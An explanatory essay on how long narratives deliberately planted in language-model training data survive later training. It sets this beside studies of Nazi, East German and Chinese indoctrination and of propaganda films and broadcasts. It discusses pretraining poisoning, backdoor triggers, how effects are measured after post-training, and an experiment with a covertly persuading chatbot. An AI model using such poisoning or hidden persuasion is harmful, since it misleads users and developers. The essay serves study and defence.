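# How durable are narratives deliberately planted in the data a language model learns from?

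## What a planted narrative is and how its durability is measured

A planted narrative is an account of events, people or things that someone deliberately puts into text so that a language model trained on that text will repeat the account or take it for granted. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to write by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to influence what a model learns. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages.

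Indoctrination can last most of a person's lifetime. Germans who went to school under the Nazis still held more antisemitic views decades later than older or younger Germans. A model has no lifetime in that sense, but it goes through several more rounds of training after it is first trained on the planted text, and any of them could weaken or erase the effect.

### How a language model is made

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and settings for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. They then scored each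 page for quality, dropped the lowest 40% within each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times to give them more weight, which is called upsampling.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Midtraining continued the same next-word prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected text. These stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and becomes more likely to give the preferred one. Olmo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of them to mathematics and coding problems where a program can check the answer.

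Planted text usually enters when a crawler copies a web page, and most of it probably gets no further. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much is lost when outsiders plant text in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the steps offline and posted nothing on live sites. Of the crawled pages they sampled, 3.4% carried comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed filters like Olmo 3's. At these rates, planted comments would survive on 0.13% of crawled pages. That isn't negligible, since Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, but it assumes a campaign that reaches every page with comments in the archive.

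None of these filters checks whether a page is true. Deduplication hinders a campaign that posts the same text everywhere, but upsampling would repeat any planted page that scored well. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting destroyed both planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

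Planted text can also enter during midtraining, since more than a fifth of Olmo 3's midtraining text again comes from Common Crawl. Post-training data is harder to reach because companies often check and curate it by hand, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. So by the time post-training begins, usually only the planted text's effect on the model is left. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retraces the later training of Olmo 3's predecessor, reports that midtraining adjusts the model on running text, whereas SFT adjusts it only on the assistant's side of the conversation. SFT therefore doesn't target the effect of the planted text unless one of those conversations touches on the same subject.

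### Four kinds of planted content

Researchers have planted different things in training text and tend to call all of it "poisoning". A false fact is a single checkable claim, such as "California is larger than Texas". A preference, or slant, favours one side without necessarily stating anything false, as in "HP printers are better than Epson printers". A narrative connects many claims through causes, motives and consequences, so that each claim makes the others easier to accept. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters.

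Results for one kind of planted material need not carry over to another, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 100 billion tokens. The dose, meaning the share of training text that was planted, was 0.1%. Some models got one of three backdoors, which made them produce gibberish, leak their confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. Others got false facts and product preferences with no trigger. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), the harmful-requests backdoor had no measurable effect on safety, but the other planted material survived.

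The team then looked for the smallest share of poisoned pretraining data that would work, but only for the gibberish backdoor, which was their most potent. It still worked at 0.001%. This result doesn't show how much text would shift a model's answers about a war or a company. Neither does the figure of 250 documents that Graf and colleagues use to estimate how many pages a campaign would need, because it comes from an experiment on backdoors by Alexandra Souly and colleagues.

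Overlap with post-training could plausibly explain the uneven survival. Ordinary conversations never contain a strange trigger followed by gibberish, so SFT doesn't train the model out of that pairing, but they do contain plenty of harmful requests followed by refusals. This is a guess, and Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful-requests behaviour properly.

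The difference between a false fact and a narrative matters just as much here. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote several paragraphs for each false claim, describing a world in which it was true, and then trained a finished assistant on 40,000 machine-written documents set in that world. The model often used the claim in later tasks that never mentioned it. They also broke the same account into single sentences and edited these directly into the model, which tended to install one aspect of the claim but no coherent belief. The two methods differ in more than format, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of format. But the team also found that varied documents spread a claim further than paraphrases of one account, which suggests that the surrounding material contributes to the spread.

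Zhang et al. and Graf et al. planted comparisons between two products, companies or facts, which are not narratives in this sense. Slocum et al. did plant narratives, but in a model that had already been post-trained, so their main tests cannot show whether a narrative would survive post-training.

### Retention

To put a number on survival one needs a clean baseline, an otherwise identical model trained without the planted text. Retention is then the planted effect left after post-training, divided by the effect in the base model:

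retention = (post-trained planted model − post-trained clean baseline) ÷ (base planted model − base clean baseline)

In an invented example, a test measures how often a model favours company A over company B. The clean base model scores 50 and the planted base model scores 70, so the planted text added 20 points. After post-training, the clean model still scores 50 and the planted model scores 55. The difference is now 5 points, so retention is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Someone who compared only the planted model's scores before and after post-training, 70 and 55, might conclude that most of the effect had survived. If post-training alone had raised the clean model's score to 54, only 1 point would be due to the planted text, and retention would be 5%.

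The ratio can mislead when the original effect is small. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model (65 million parameters), a dose of 0.1% moved the base model by 18.6 points and the SFT model by 7.4, a retention of 40%. At a hundredth of that dose, the shifts were 3.0 and 1.8 points, a retention of 60%. This isn't good evidence that low doses last longer, because a shift of 1.8 points on a test built from three pairs of companies may be little more than noise.

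Many studies don't report the numbers needed for the calculation. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training compared with clean models. They describe their base models only through examples, so their work shows that some effects survive but not what fraction.

### Fading, returning, and where to look

Retention is how much of the effect remains at one point in training. Finding out whether the effect fades with more training requires measuring retention repeatedly as training continues. If 25% of the effect remains after a short round of SFT, it might level off there or keep falling toward zero.

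An effect can also return after it seems to be gone. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small test model that had memorised a secret, which the researchers then suppressed by editing the model. Training on the secret again brought it back within one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. Training on background text that never mentioned the secret did not bring it back. However, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which apparently removed knowledge came back after brief training on only loosely related data.

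The answers to these questions also depend on what one measures. The most obvious method is to ask the model questions and judge its replies. This is closest to what users experience, but it's coarse, because the probability a model assigns to a claim can rise a good deal without changing its answer.

Measuring probabilities detects smaller shifts. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can check whether it finds "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both measured slant this way. *Layer of Truth* (2025) even defines a model's belief as a learned preference between competing factual answers. Probabilities can also reveal traces of training that no longer appear in the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers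 trained models on one set of texts and then trained them further until their behaviour scored the same as before, but the probability of the earlier texts never returned to its original level.

The third place to look is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect something from those numbers, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. When Slocum and colleagues only instructed a model to accept a false claim, it used the claim in its answers, but its activations for the claim still differed from those for real knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training can remove this difference. After suitable training, an internal signal of falsity was 0.013 for false statements in a tagged part of the prompt and 0.010 for true ones.

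*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of these measures changing at different speeds. The team pretrained small models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. Internally, they continued to treat deleted and surviving expressions as equivalent for orders of magnitude more training steps, and could still use the deleted ones as context for predicting what came next. The time until the output changed scaled with the inverse of the learning rate (how far each step moves the model), and the time until the internal change scaled with its inverse square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. An artificial grammar is very different from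 political propaganda, but the team saw a similar gap between output and internal change in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

### A small stage with a large effect

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on 3.4 billion tokens, roughly one for every 1,700 in pretraining. The version trained to reason at length used 45.4 billion, still under 1% of the pretraining total. Yet this small stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it can greatly shrink a planted effect. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, a planted preference of 19.0 points fell to 2.6 after SFT on chat and safety conversations that were not designed to correct it.

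One explanation is that post-training adds little to what a model knows or can do. The superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training only teaches it which style of response to use. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the claim precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to perform a task well. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly. They also found that a pretrained model can perform strongly but may need a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and that post-training shortens this by several orders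 of magnitude. Post-training therefore has a large effect, mainly by making the model's existing capabilities easy to access.

If that holds for beliefs as well as skills, a planted narrative could disappear from a model's answers but remain in the model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two safety studies that suggest something similar, finding that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and a slant towards one company is not obviously like any of these.

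The result from Graf and colleagues is also some evidence against the hypothesis, because they measured probabilities as well as answers, and the probabilities had moved most of the way back. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because they questioned the base model in the format of the planted text and the SFT model in a chat format. The rest could be real forgetting, or a preference that survives in the activations, which they did not measure.

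## Surveys of people who grew up under indoctrination

Researchers can't observe how the same person would have turned out without propaganda. The closest they can get to a clean baseline is a survey that compares people who went to school under a regime with similar people who went to school before it, after it or somewhere else. Economists have made such comparisons for Nazi Germany, East Germany and China. In all three, the teaching seems to have had a lasting effect, but the size of the effect varies, and so does the risk that something else caused it.

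### Germans born in the 1930s

After 1933 the Nazi government put racial doctrine into every school subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) cites an arithmetic exercise that called Jews aliens and asked pupils to calculate what percentage of the population was Jewish. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. All of this stopped in 1945, and open antisemitism, which had been state policy, became taboo.

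To see what was left, Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of ALLBUS, the German General Social Survey. They kept about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Interviewers had asked them seven questions:

- whether Jews have too much influence in the world
- whether Jews are partly responsible for their own persecution
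- whether Jews exploit their status as victims
- whether Jews should have equal rights
- whether the respondent feels ashamed of German crimes against Jews
- how the respondent would feel about a Jewish neighbour
- how the respondent would feel about a Jew marrying into the family

Voigtländer and Voth put every answer on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most hostile. They define committed antisemites as people who scored 6 or 7 on each of the first three questions, and around 4% of respondents met that definition.

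About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After adjusting for education, sex, city size and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the gap at 5.8 percentage points. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3.5 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, the 1930s cohort made up only about 17% of the sample, so the result rests on about 70 committed antisemites.

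The shift in average views was much smaller. Averaged over all seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than other cohorts, whose mean was 3.15. Most people who went through Nazi schools ended up with views close to those of other Germans, but the extreme minority among them was more than twice its usual size.

People born in the 1920s ought to show the effect at least as strongly, since they spent their teens in the Hitler Youth. Their average views are more hostile, but only the women among them are more often committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical young men died in the war, many of them as volunteers in the Waffen-SS, which had especially heavy losses. They show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample in places with more antisemitic activity before and during the war. This is an after-the-fact explanation, but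 the result for women fits it. If it is right, the survey understates the effect of the teaching.

The other puzzle is how young some of the affected people were. A child born in 1939 was six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children already favour their own group before they start school, and that memoirs describe nationalist instruction at five and six. Their earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), divides the birth years differently. It reports that about 7% of people born between 1935 and 1944 were committed antisemites, close to the figure for those born in the two decades before. This is a little awkward for an explanation based on schools, because the oldest of them were ten in 1945 and the youngest were babies. Their antisemitism probably came at least partly from parents, or from the years after the war.

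### Telling a generation from an age group

Older people may differ from younger ones because of when they were born or because of how old they are, and a survey year can have its own effect on everyone. Statisticians call these cohort, age and period effects, and write an attitude as a sum of the three:

attitude = effect of age + effect of birth year + effect of survey year

Survey year equals birth year plus age, so a statistical model can divide a steady trend among the effects of age, birth year and survey year in different ways and still make the same predictions. If hostility rises evenly with age across a sample, people may be growing more hostile as they get older, or each generation may be slightly less hostile than the one before. More survey rounds don't remove the ambiguity, because the equation holds in every round.

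People born in the 1930s were more often committed antisemites than either younger or older people. A steady effect of ageing can't explain this pattern, because it would have made the oldest respondents the most hostile. The size of the difference depends on which cohorts are compared. When Voigtländer and Voth kept only people born before 1950, the gap in committed antisemitism shrank from 5.8 to 3.9 points and the gap in average views from 0.35 to 0.20. Roughly a third or more of each gap thus came from the contrast with much younger Germans.

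The comparison cannot show that school lessons caused the bump in antisemitism, because the same children also lived through bombing, hunger, flight and occupation. In their 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth tested whether bombing could explain it. They found that neither the amount of rubble in a city nor the share of homes destroyed predicted antisemitism there, even among people born between 1920 and 1939. The effect of schooling cannot be tested by comparing towns in this way, because every German school taught the doctrine. Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organisations largely by elimination, after finding that local numbers of radios, cinema seats and party members made no difference.

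### Where prejudice was already common

Antisemitism already varied from place to place before the Nazis came to power. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties whose main programme was hostility to Jews ran for the German parliament, and they won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. Around 2000, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had been strongest, compared with a little over 2% in the third where they had been weakest.

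The schooling also seems to have worked better where the old parties had won votes. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by 4.3 percentage points where those parties had won no votes. Their estimates imply an increase of about 8.3 percentage points where the parties had averaged 10%. In the working paper, the effect was weaker in left-wing cities. On the 7-point scale of average views, people born between 1920 and 1939 scored 0.58 points above other cohorts in cities where Social Democrats and Communists had no support, but only about 0.12 points above them where the left had been strongest.

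Voigtländer and Voth take this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits existing beliefs. It could equally be that children who heard the same thing from teachers, parents and neighbours had nobody to contradict it, whereas somebody in a Social Democratic household might have done so. The survey data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Part of an indoctrinated belief's durability may come from people passing it on rather than from one person's memory. In towns where the 1930s cohort has an especially high share of extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, are also more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. Voigtländer and Voth call this an echo of the indoctrination, but an unmeasured feature of those towns might explain the antisemitism in both the older and younger groups.

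### Six centuries in the same towns

The boldest claim of this sort is that antisemitism persisted in German towns from the Black Death into the 20th century. In 1348–50 people in many German towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the plague and murdered them. In a companion study of more than 300 towns, which the working paper summarises, Voigtländer and Voth found that these pogroms predict violence against Jews in the 1920s, votes for the Nazi party, antisemitic letters, deportations and attacks on synagogues. By the 16th century most of the larger cities had no Jewish community left, so the hostility would have had to pass through many generations who seldom met a Jew.

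In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly objects to the statistics behind many findings of this type. Nearby places resemble each other, so thirty neighbouring towns may share a religion, a dialect, a type of farming and a former ruler. Treating them as thirty independent pieces of evidence makes the error margins far too narrow, and two unrelated variables that both vary smoothly across a country can then look strongly connected. Kelly generated random noise with a realistic spatial pattern and found that, in many published studies, it fitted the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable did.

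The objection applies to the link between old votes and modern attitudes as well as to the pogroms. Voigtländer and Voth's error margins account for similarities among people in the same town, but not for similarities between neighbouring towns.

One reply is to compare each town with others nearby. The working paper does this for the election results of 1890 to 1933, matching cities on longitude and latitude among other things. The link with committed antisemitism held, while the link with average views weakened. Another reply points to where the link is weaker. After 1945, millions of Germans expelled from Eastern Europe had to settle wherever housing was still standing, and the old votes predict modern attitudes less well in cities that took in an above-median share of them. That makes sense if neighbours and parents pass on beliefs, and there's no obvious reason spatial noise would produce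 the same pattern. Neither reply shows that the error margins are right, which matters most for the claim about the Middle Ages because it spans the longest period.

The finding about the 1930s cohort is much less exposed, because people of every birth decade live all over the map.

### Attempts to undo the teaching

After the war, the four occupying powers each tried in different ways to purge Nazis from public life and change what Germans believed. The American programme was the broadest. It affected about a quarter of the population in the American zone, dismissed party members according to rank, and made many people visit concentration camps or sit through films about the Holocaust. It often punished minor offenders quickly, while many important Nazis, whose cases came last, escaped punishment. German support for the programme fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. The British concentrated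 on powerful Nazis, and in 1946 the public in their zone generally wanted them to be stricter. Soviet officials removed compromised judges and administrators but encouraged ordinary Nazi party members to join the Communists.

Voigtländer and Voth compared the former zones half a century later:

| Former zone | Committed antisemites, 1996 and 2006 |
|---|---|
| American | 6.7% |
| British | 3.9% |
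| Soviet | 3.0% |
| French (few towns) | 7.6% |

On the 7-point scale, average views in the British zone were 0.35 points less hostile than in the American zone, a difference as large as the one between the 1930s cohort and everyone else. After adjusting for votes before 1933, the difference was 0.24 to 0.35 points. When the comparison was limited to places within 100 kilometres of the border between the two zones, the difference was 0.35 or more in two of three versions. In the third, which adjusted for votes in 1890–1912 and had fewer respondents, it fell to 0.13 and could have been due to chance.

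*Hatred transformed* (Voth and Voigtländer, 2012), a summary for general readers, concludes that low-pressure measures with public support may work best, and that the American programme produced a considerable backlash. The numbers don't establish this, because there were only four zones, they differed in religion and regional history, and the Soviet one then had forty years of communist rule. The comparison also lacks a measurement of attitudes in each zone at the start, so we can't tell whether the Americans hardened beliefs or the British softened them. It does make it hard to believe that the most extensive re-education was the most effective.

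Attitudes across the country changed slowly. The American military government estimated in 1946 that almost 40% of Germans in its surveys were antisemites. German surveys put the share at about a third in the early 1950s and found similar proportions into the 1970s. In a West German poll of 1989, 14% of respondents had strongly or significantly negative views of Jews. These surveys used different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of decline, but they show no sign of a sudden drop after 1945.

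Schools can also produce the opposite of what a government wants. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to assimilate the children of German immigrants. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka compared people who were of school age under the bans with others who were not. As adults, the affected German-Americans were more likely to marry within their own group and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. This evidence is unusually convincing because it comes from records of what people did rather than from interviews. But a language ban attacks an identity that children already have at home, so it is closer to re-educating adults than to teaching a child something new. Like the results from left-wing cities, Fouka's findings suggest that families can resist a school's influence.

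### East Germans and the state

The 1930s cohort has no comparison group of the same age that grew up in Germany without Nazi rule. For communism, the division of Germany created such a group. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a state that ran most of the economy and taught that society determines a person's fortunes, while West Germans of the same ages lived in a market economy. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) asked whether the two groups still wanted different things from government after reunification.

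In 1997 and 2002, participants in a German survey that returns to the same households every year answered questions about who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. There were about 11,400 answers from the western sample and 7,000 from the eastern. In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that this was only or mostly the state's job, after adjustment for income, employment, education and family size.

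The control group also helps with the age problem. Older West Germans were less favourable to the state than younger ones, whereas older East Germans were more favourable. If ageing caused the eastern pattern, the west should show it too. The gap also grew with time spent under communism. It was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, among people born after 1975, who had lived under communism only as children or young teenagers, and 21 to 49 points among people born in or before 1930.

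By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Assuming the trend stayed linear, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference would almost disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two-thirds of the convergence remained when they followed only people who had answered in both years, so that part came from individuals changing their views. The other third came from older people dying and younger ones entering the survey.

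The straight-line projection was optimistic, because two survey rounds were too few to show convergence levelling off. When the panel repeated the questions in 2017, convergence had slowed sharply. People who had answered in all three years had, on average, moved no closer together since 2002, so most of the further narrowing came from generational change. Young adults born after reunification to eastern parents still leaned more towards the state on some of the questions.

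The gap between East and West Germans may partly reflect who left. Around 3 million people moved from East Germany to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who liked the state least may have been the most eager to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap due only to migration would not have narrowed among the same people between 1997 and 2002, as this one did. Migration could still explain the part of the gap that remained. A bigger problem for applying the study to planted narratives is that East Germans had not only been taught to expect much from the state, but had also lived for decades with guaranteed jobs and benefits, and then through mass unemployment. The study measures the effect of the whole system, in which propaganda may have played a small part.

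### China's new textbooks

Isolating the effect of teaching requires a change in what schools teach while everything else stays the same. China came close to this between 2004 and 2010, when the government introduced a new high school politics curriculum with the stated aim of giving students a "correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and each switched all at once, so students who entered the same school one year apart could study entirely different books.

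Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. The students came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. In its simplest form the method, called difference in differences, is this:

effect of the new books = (change between cohorts in a province that switched) − (change between the same cohorts in provinces that did not)

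The first bracket removes permanent differences between provinces, and the subtraction removes changes that affected that generation everywhere. A rival explanation would need a cause that affected students who entered in the year their province changed its books, but not those who entered the year before.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and less effective, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy. The reform aimed for all of these changes. The typical shift was 10 to 20% of a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers between students), which is clear in the statistics but would be hard to notice in conversation. Trust in banks, foreign investors, charities and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting in general.

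Some evidence suggests that the students were not just repeating what they had learned to say. Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from existing social surveys so that the survey would not resemble an exam, and the answers covered the whole scale. Two-thirds of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Students with the new textbooks were also less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but other behaviour, such as voting and working with ethnic minorities, showed no significant change.

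Some of the lessons did not work. The new textbooks promoted environmental protection, but students became slightly less willing to prioritize it. That difference could be chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as competing with economic growth, which the government also promoted. Students' views of national and ethnic identity barely changed either. On these topics, a message in a compulsory textbook, backed by a university entrance exam, was evidently not enough to change students' views.

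This is the best evidence that the content of teaching can change political attitudes, but it is weaker evidence on how long the change lasts, because the oldest students had left school only four years earlier. Within that time the effect did not seem to fade. The first cohorts to use the new books differed from those taught with the old books about as much as later cohorts did. These students also still lived under the government that wrote the books, while the Germans in the other surveys had spent decades under governments that taught something else.

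## Studies of propaganda films and broadcasts, and of how fast persuasion fades

If a film lasting a few hours can change people for decades, then a lasting effect doesn't require years of schooling. Films and broadcasts are also easier to study than schools, because they often reach some places and miss others for reasons unrelated to what people there believe. For example, a hill may block a radio signal, or a touring film may skip a town with no suitable theatre. In these natural experiments, researchers use the places that missed the message as the clean baseline, as long as they were otherwise similar to the places it reached.

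### A film that toured America

*The Birth of a Nation*, a silent film of 1915, retells the American Civil War and its aftermath, portraying Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan, which had dissolved in the 1870s, as heroes. About 10 million people bought tickets in the first two years, equal to roughly a fifth of white American adults. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) treat the film as a means of spreading the Lost Cause, a racist account of the war that, like a planted narrative, tied many claims together.

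The film *The Birth of a Nation* needed a large theatre, special projectors and a full orchestra, so companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. In a paper named after the film, Ang (2023) used old newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to date its first showing in 621 counties. Ang then tracked racial violence in each county before and after that date, relative to other counties in the same state.

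In the month after the film arrived, lynchings were about four times as frequent as usual. But they were rare, and only 15 of the 621 counties had a lynching or race riot in the following year. By the standard test, if the film had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least as large as the observed one about 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% for riots. Ang also assigned the film's arrival dates at random 500 times. Only two of these random schedules gave a larger jump in lynchings than the real dates did, but 37 gave a larger jump in riots. Violence did not rise similarly after the arrival of *Mickey*, a popular comedy of 1918.

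The evidence on the Klan's revival is stronger. William Simmons, a preacher, refounded the Klan in Georgia in late 1915, a week before the film opened in Atlanta, and advertised for members next to the showtimes. By 1924 the organisation had over 4 million members. Some 56% of the counties that showed the film had a Klan chapter by 1930, compared with 25% of the others. But the film went mostly to larger and more urban counties, which might have attracted the Klan anyway. Ang therefore compared counties that already had a theatre in 1914 with counties that did not, and calculated, in simplified form:

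effect of the film = (extra chance of a Klan chapter where there was a theatre) ÷ (extra chance of a screening where there was a theatre)

As an invented example, suppose that having a theatre raised the chance of a screening by 30 percentage points and the chance of a Klan chapter by 15. The film's estimated effect would be 15 ÷ 0.30, or 50 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if theatres influenced the Klan only through this film. If 3 of the 15 points came from something else about towns with theatres, dividing by 0.30 would turn that 3-point error into a 10-point error in the estimate.

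Ang's estimate is 66 points, about twice the raw gap between the two groups of counties. Ang attributes the difference to screenings missing from the newspaper record and to distributors who preferred wealthy cities where the Klan recruited poorly. Kansas is a useful check because its governor banned the film. Counties there with theatres were no more likely to have Klan chapters than those without, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a single state. Theatres that opened after 1918, when the tour was almost over, didn't predict chapters either.

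Ang then looked for effects a century later. Showing the film is associated with a 37-percentage-point higher chance of a hate group in that county between 2000 and 2019, and with 1.2 more hate crimes a year per 100,000 residents over the same period, which is 85% of the average rate. Surveys offer some evidence that attitudes differed too. In 1946, people in states where the film had reached more of the population knew more about the Klan and were less keen to ban it. In the 1970s, people in counties that had shown the film rated Black people and civil rights leaders less favourably. Most of that difference came from a larger minority with extremely negative views, which resembles the pattern among Germans born in the 1930s.

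*A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, published in response, calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The timing allows for other causes. Ang's data include only five Klan chapters before the end of 1919, when the tour finished, and 1,047 by 1925, after the Klan had set up a recruiting department. The film may have influenced where recruiters succeeded more than whether the Klan grew. Ang addressed Morgan Kelly's objection that neighbouring places resemble each other, and the results stayed significant or nearly so. A link between the film and the Klan seems likely, but the 66-point estimate and the estimated effects a century later depend on too many assumptions for their exact sizes to be reliable.

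### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. While the democratic government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, the stations broadcast in favour of the Nazis to the same audience. By the last competitive election, five weeks later, radio was increasing Nazi support.

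Both effects are immediate, and both concern how people voted rather than their attitudes. The reversal suggests that the earlier pro-government news gave listeners little lasting protection against a few weeks of the opposite message, although by then the Nazis also controlled the police and were intimidating their opponents.

Once the dictatorship was in place, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been common, and that they reduced attacks and denunciations where it had been rare. Radio could have influenced what adults did at the time without adding much to what children came to believe at school, which would explain why Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radios in an area had no lasting effect.

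The Rwandan station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing it caused by comparing villages with different radio coverage. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, coverage varied because of Rwanda's hills, and the study measured violence using prosecutions after the genocide. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10% of the total. The broadcasts caused more militia violence by drawing in people from neighbouring villages than by influencing villages that could receive them.

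A village in range of the transmitter might have had few working radios, so coverage doesn't show how many people listened. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns acts within weeks or months of a broadcast. People may have joined in because they believed what they heard, because they feared the militias, or because they heard on the radio that others would take part. Only the first is a change of belief, and no one measured whether it lasted.

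### Experiments that measure the fading

Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) measured the effects of real campaign advertising in a randomised experiment during the 2006 race for governor of Texas. The incumbent's campaign let them use about $2 million of television and radio advertising, and they chose at random when the television ads would start in each media market and how many would run. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes the effects on voting preferences as "strong but short-lived" in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. The effects were gone within about a week. Gerber and colleagues think the ads mostly brought the candidate to mind, which would explain why the effect ended so soon after the ads did.

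Repeating a message quietly over a longer period doesn't necessarily work better. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

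Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. The team measured the 21-point shift right after the conversation and did not check whether it lasted.

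The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, with the sentences that mentioned basic income totaling 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

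The effect of the covert arguments may also have faded over days. It was 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within a week, and 0.034 among all participants. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as causal, because people who talk about the economy more often may differ in other ways.

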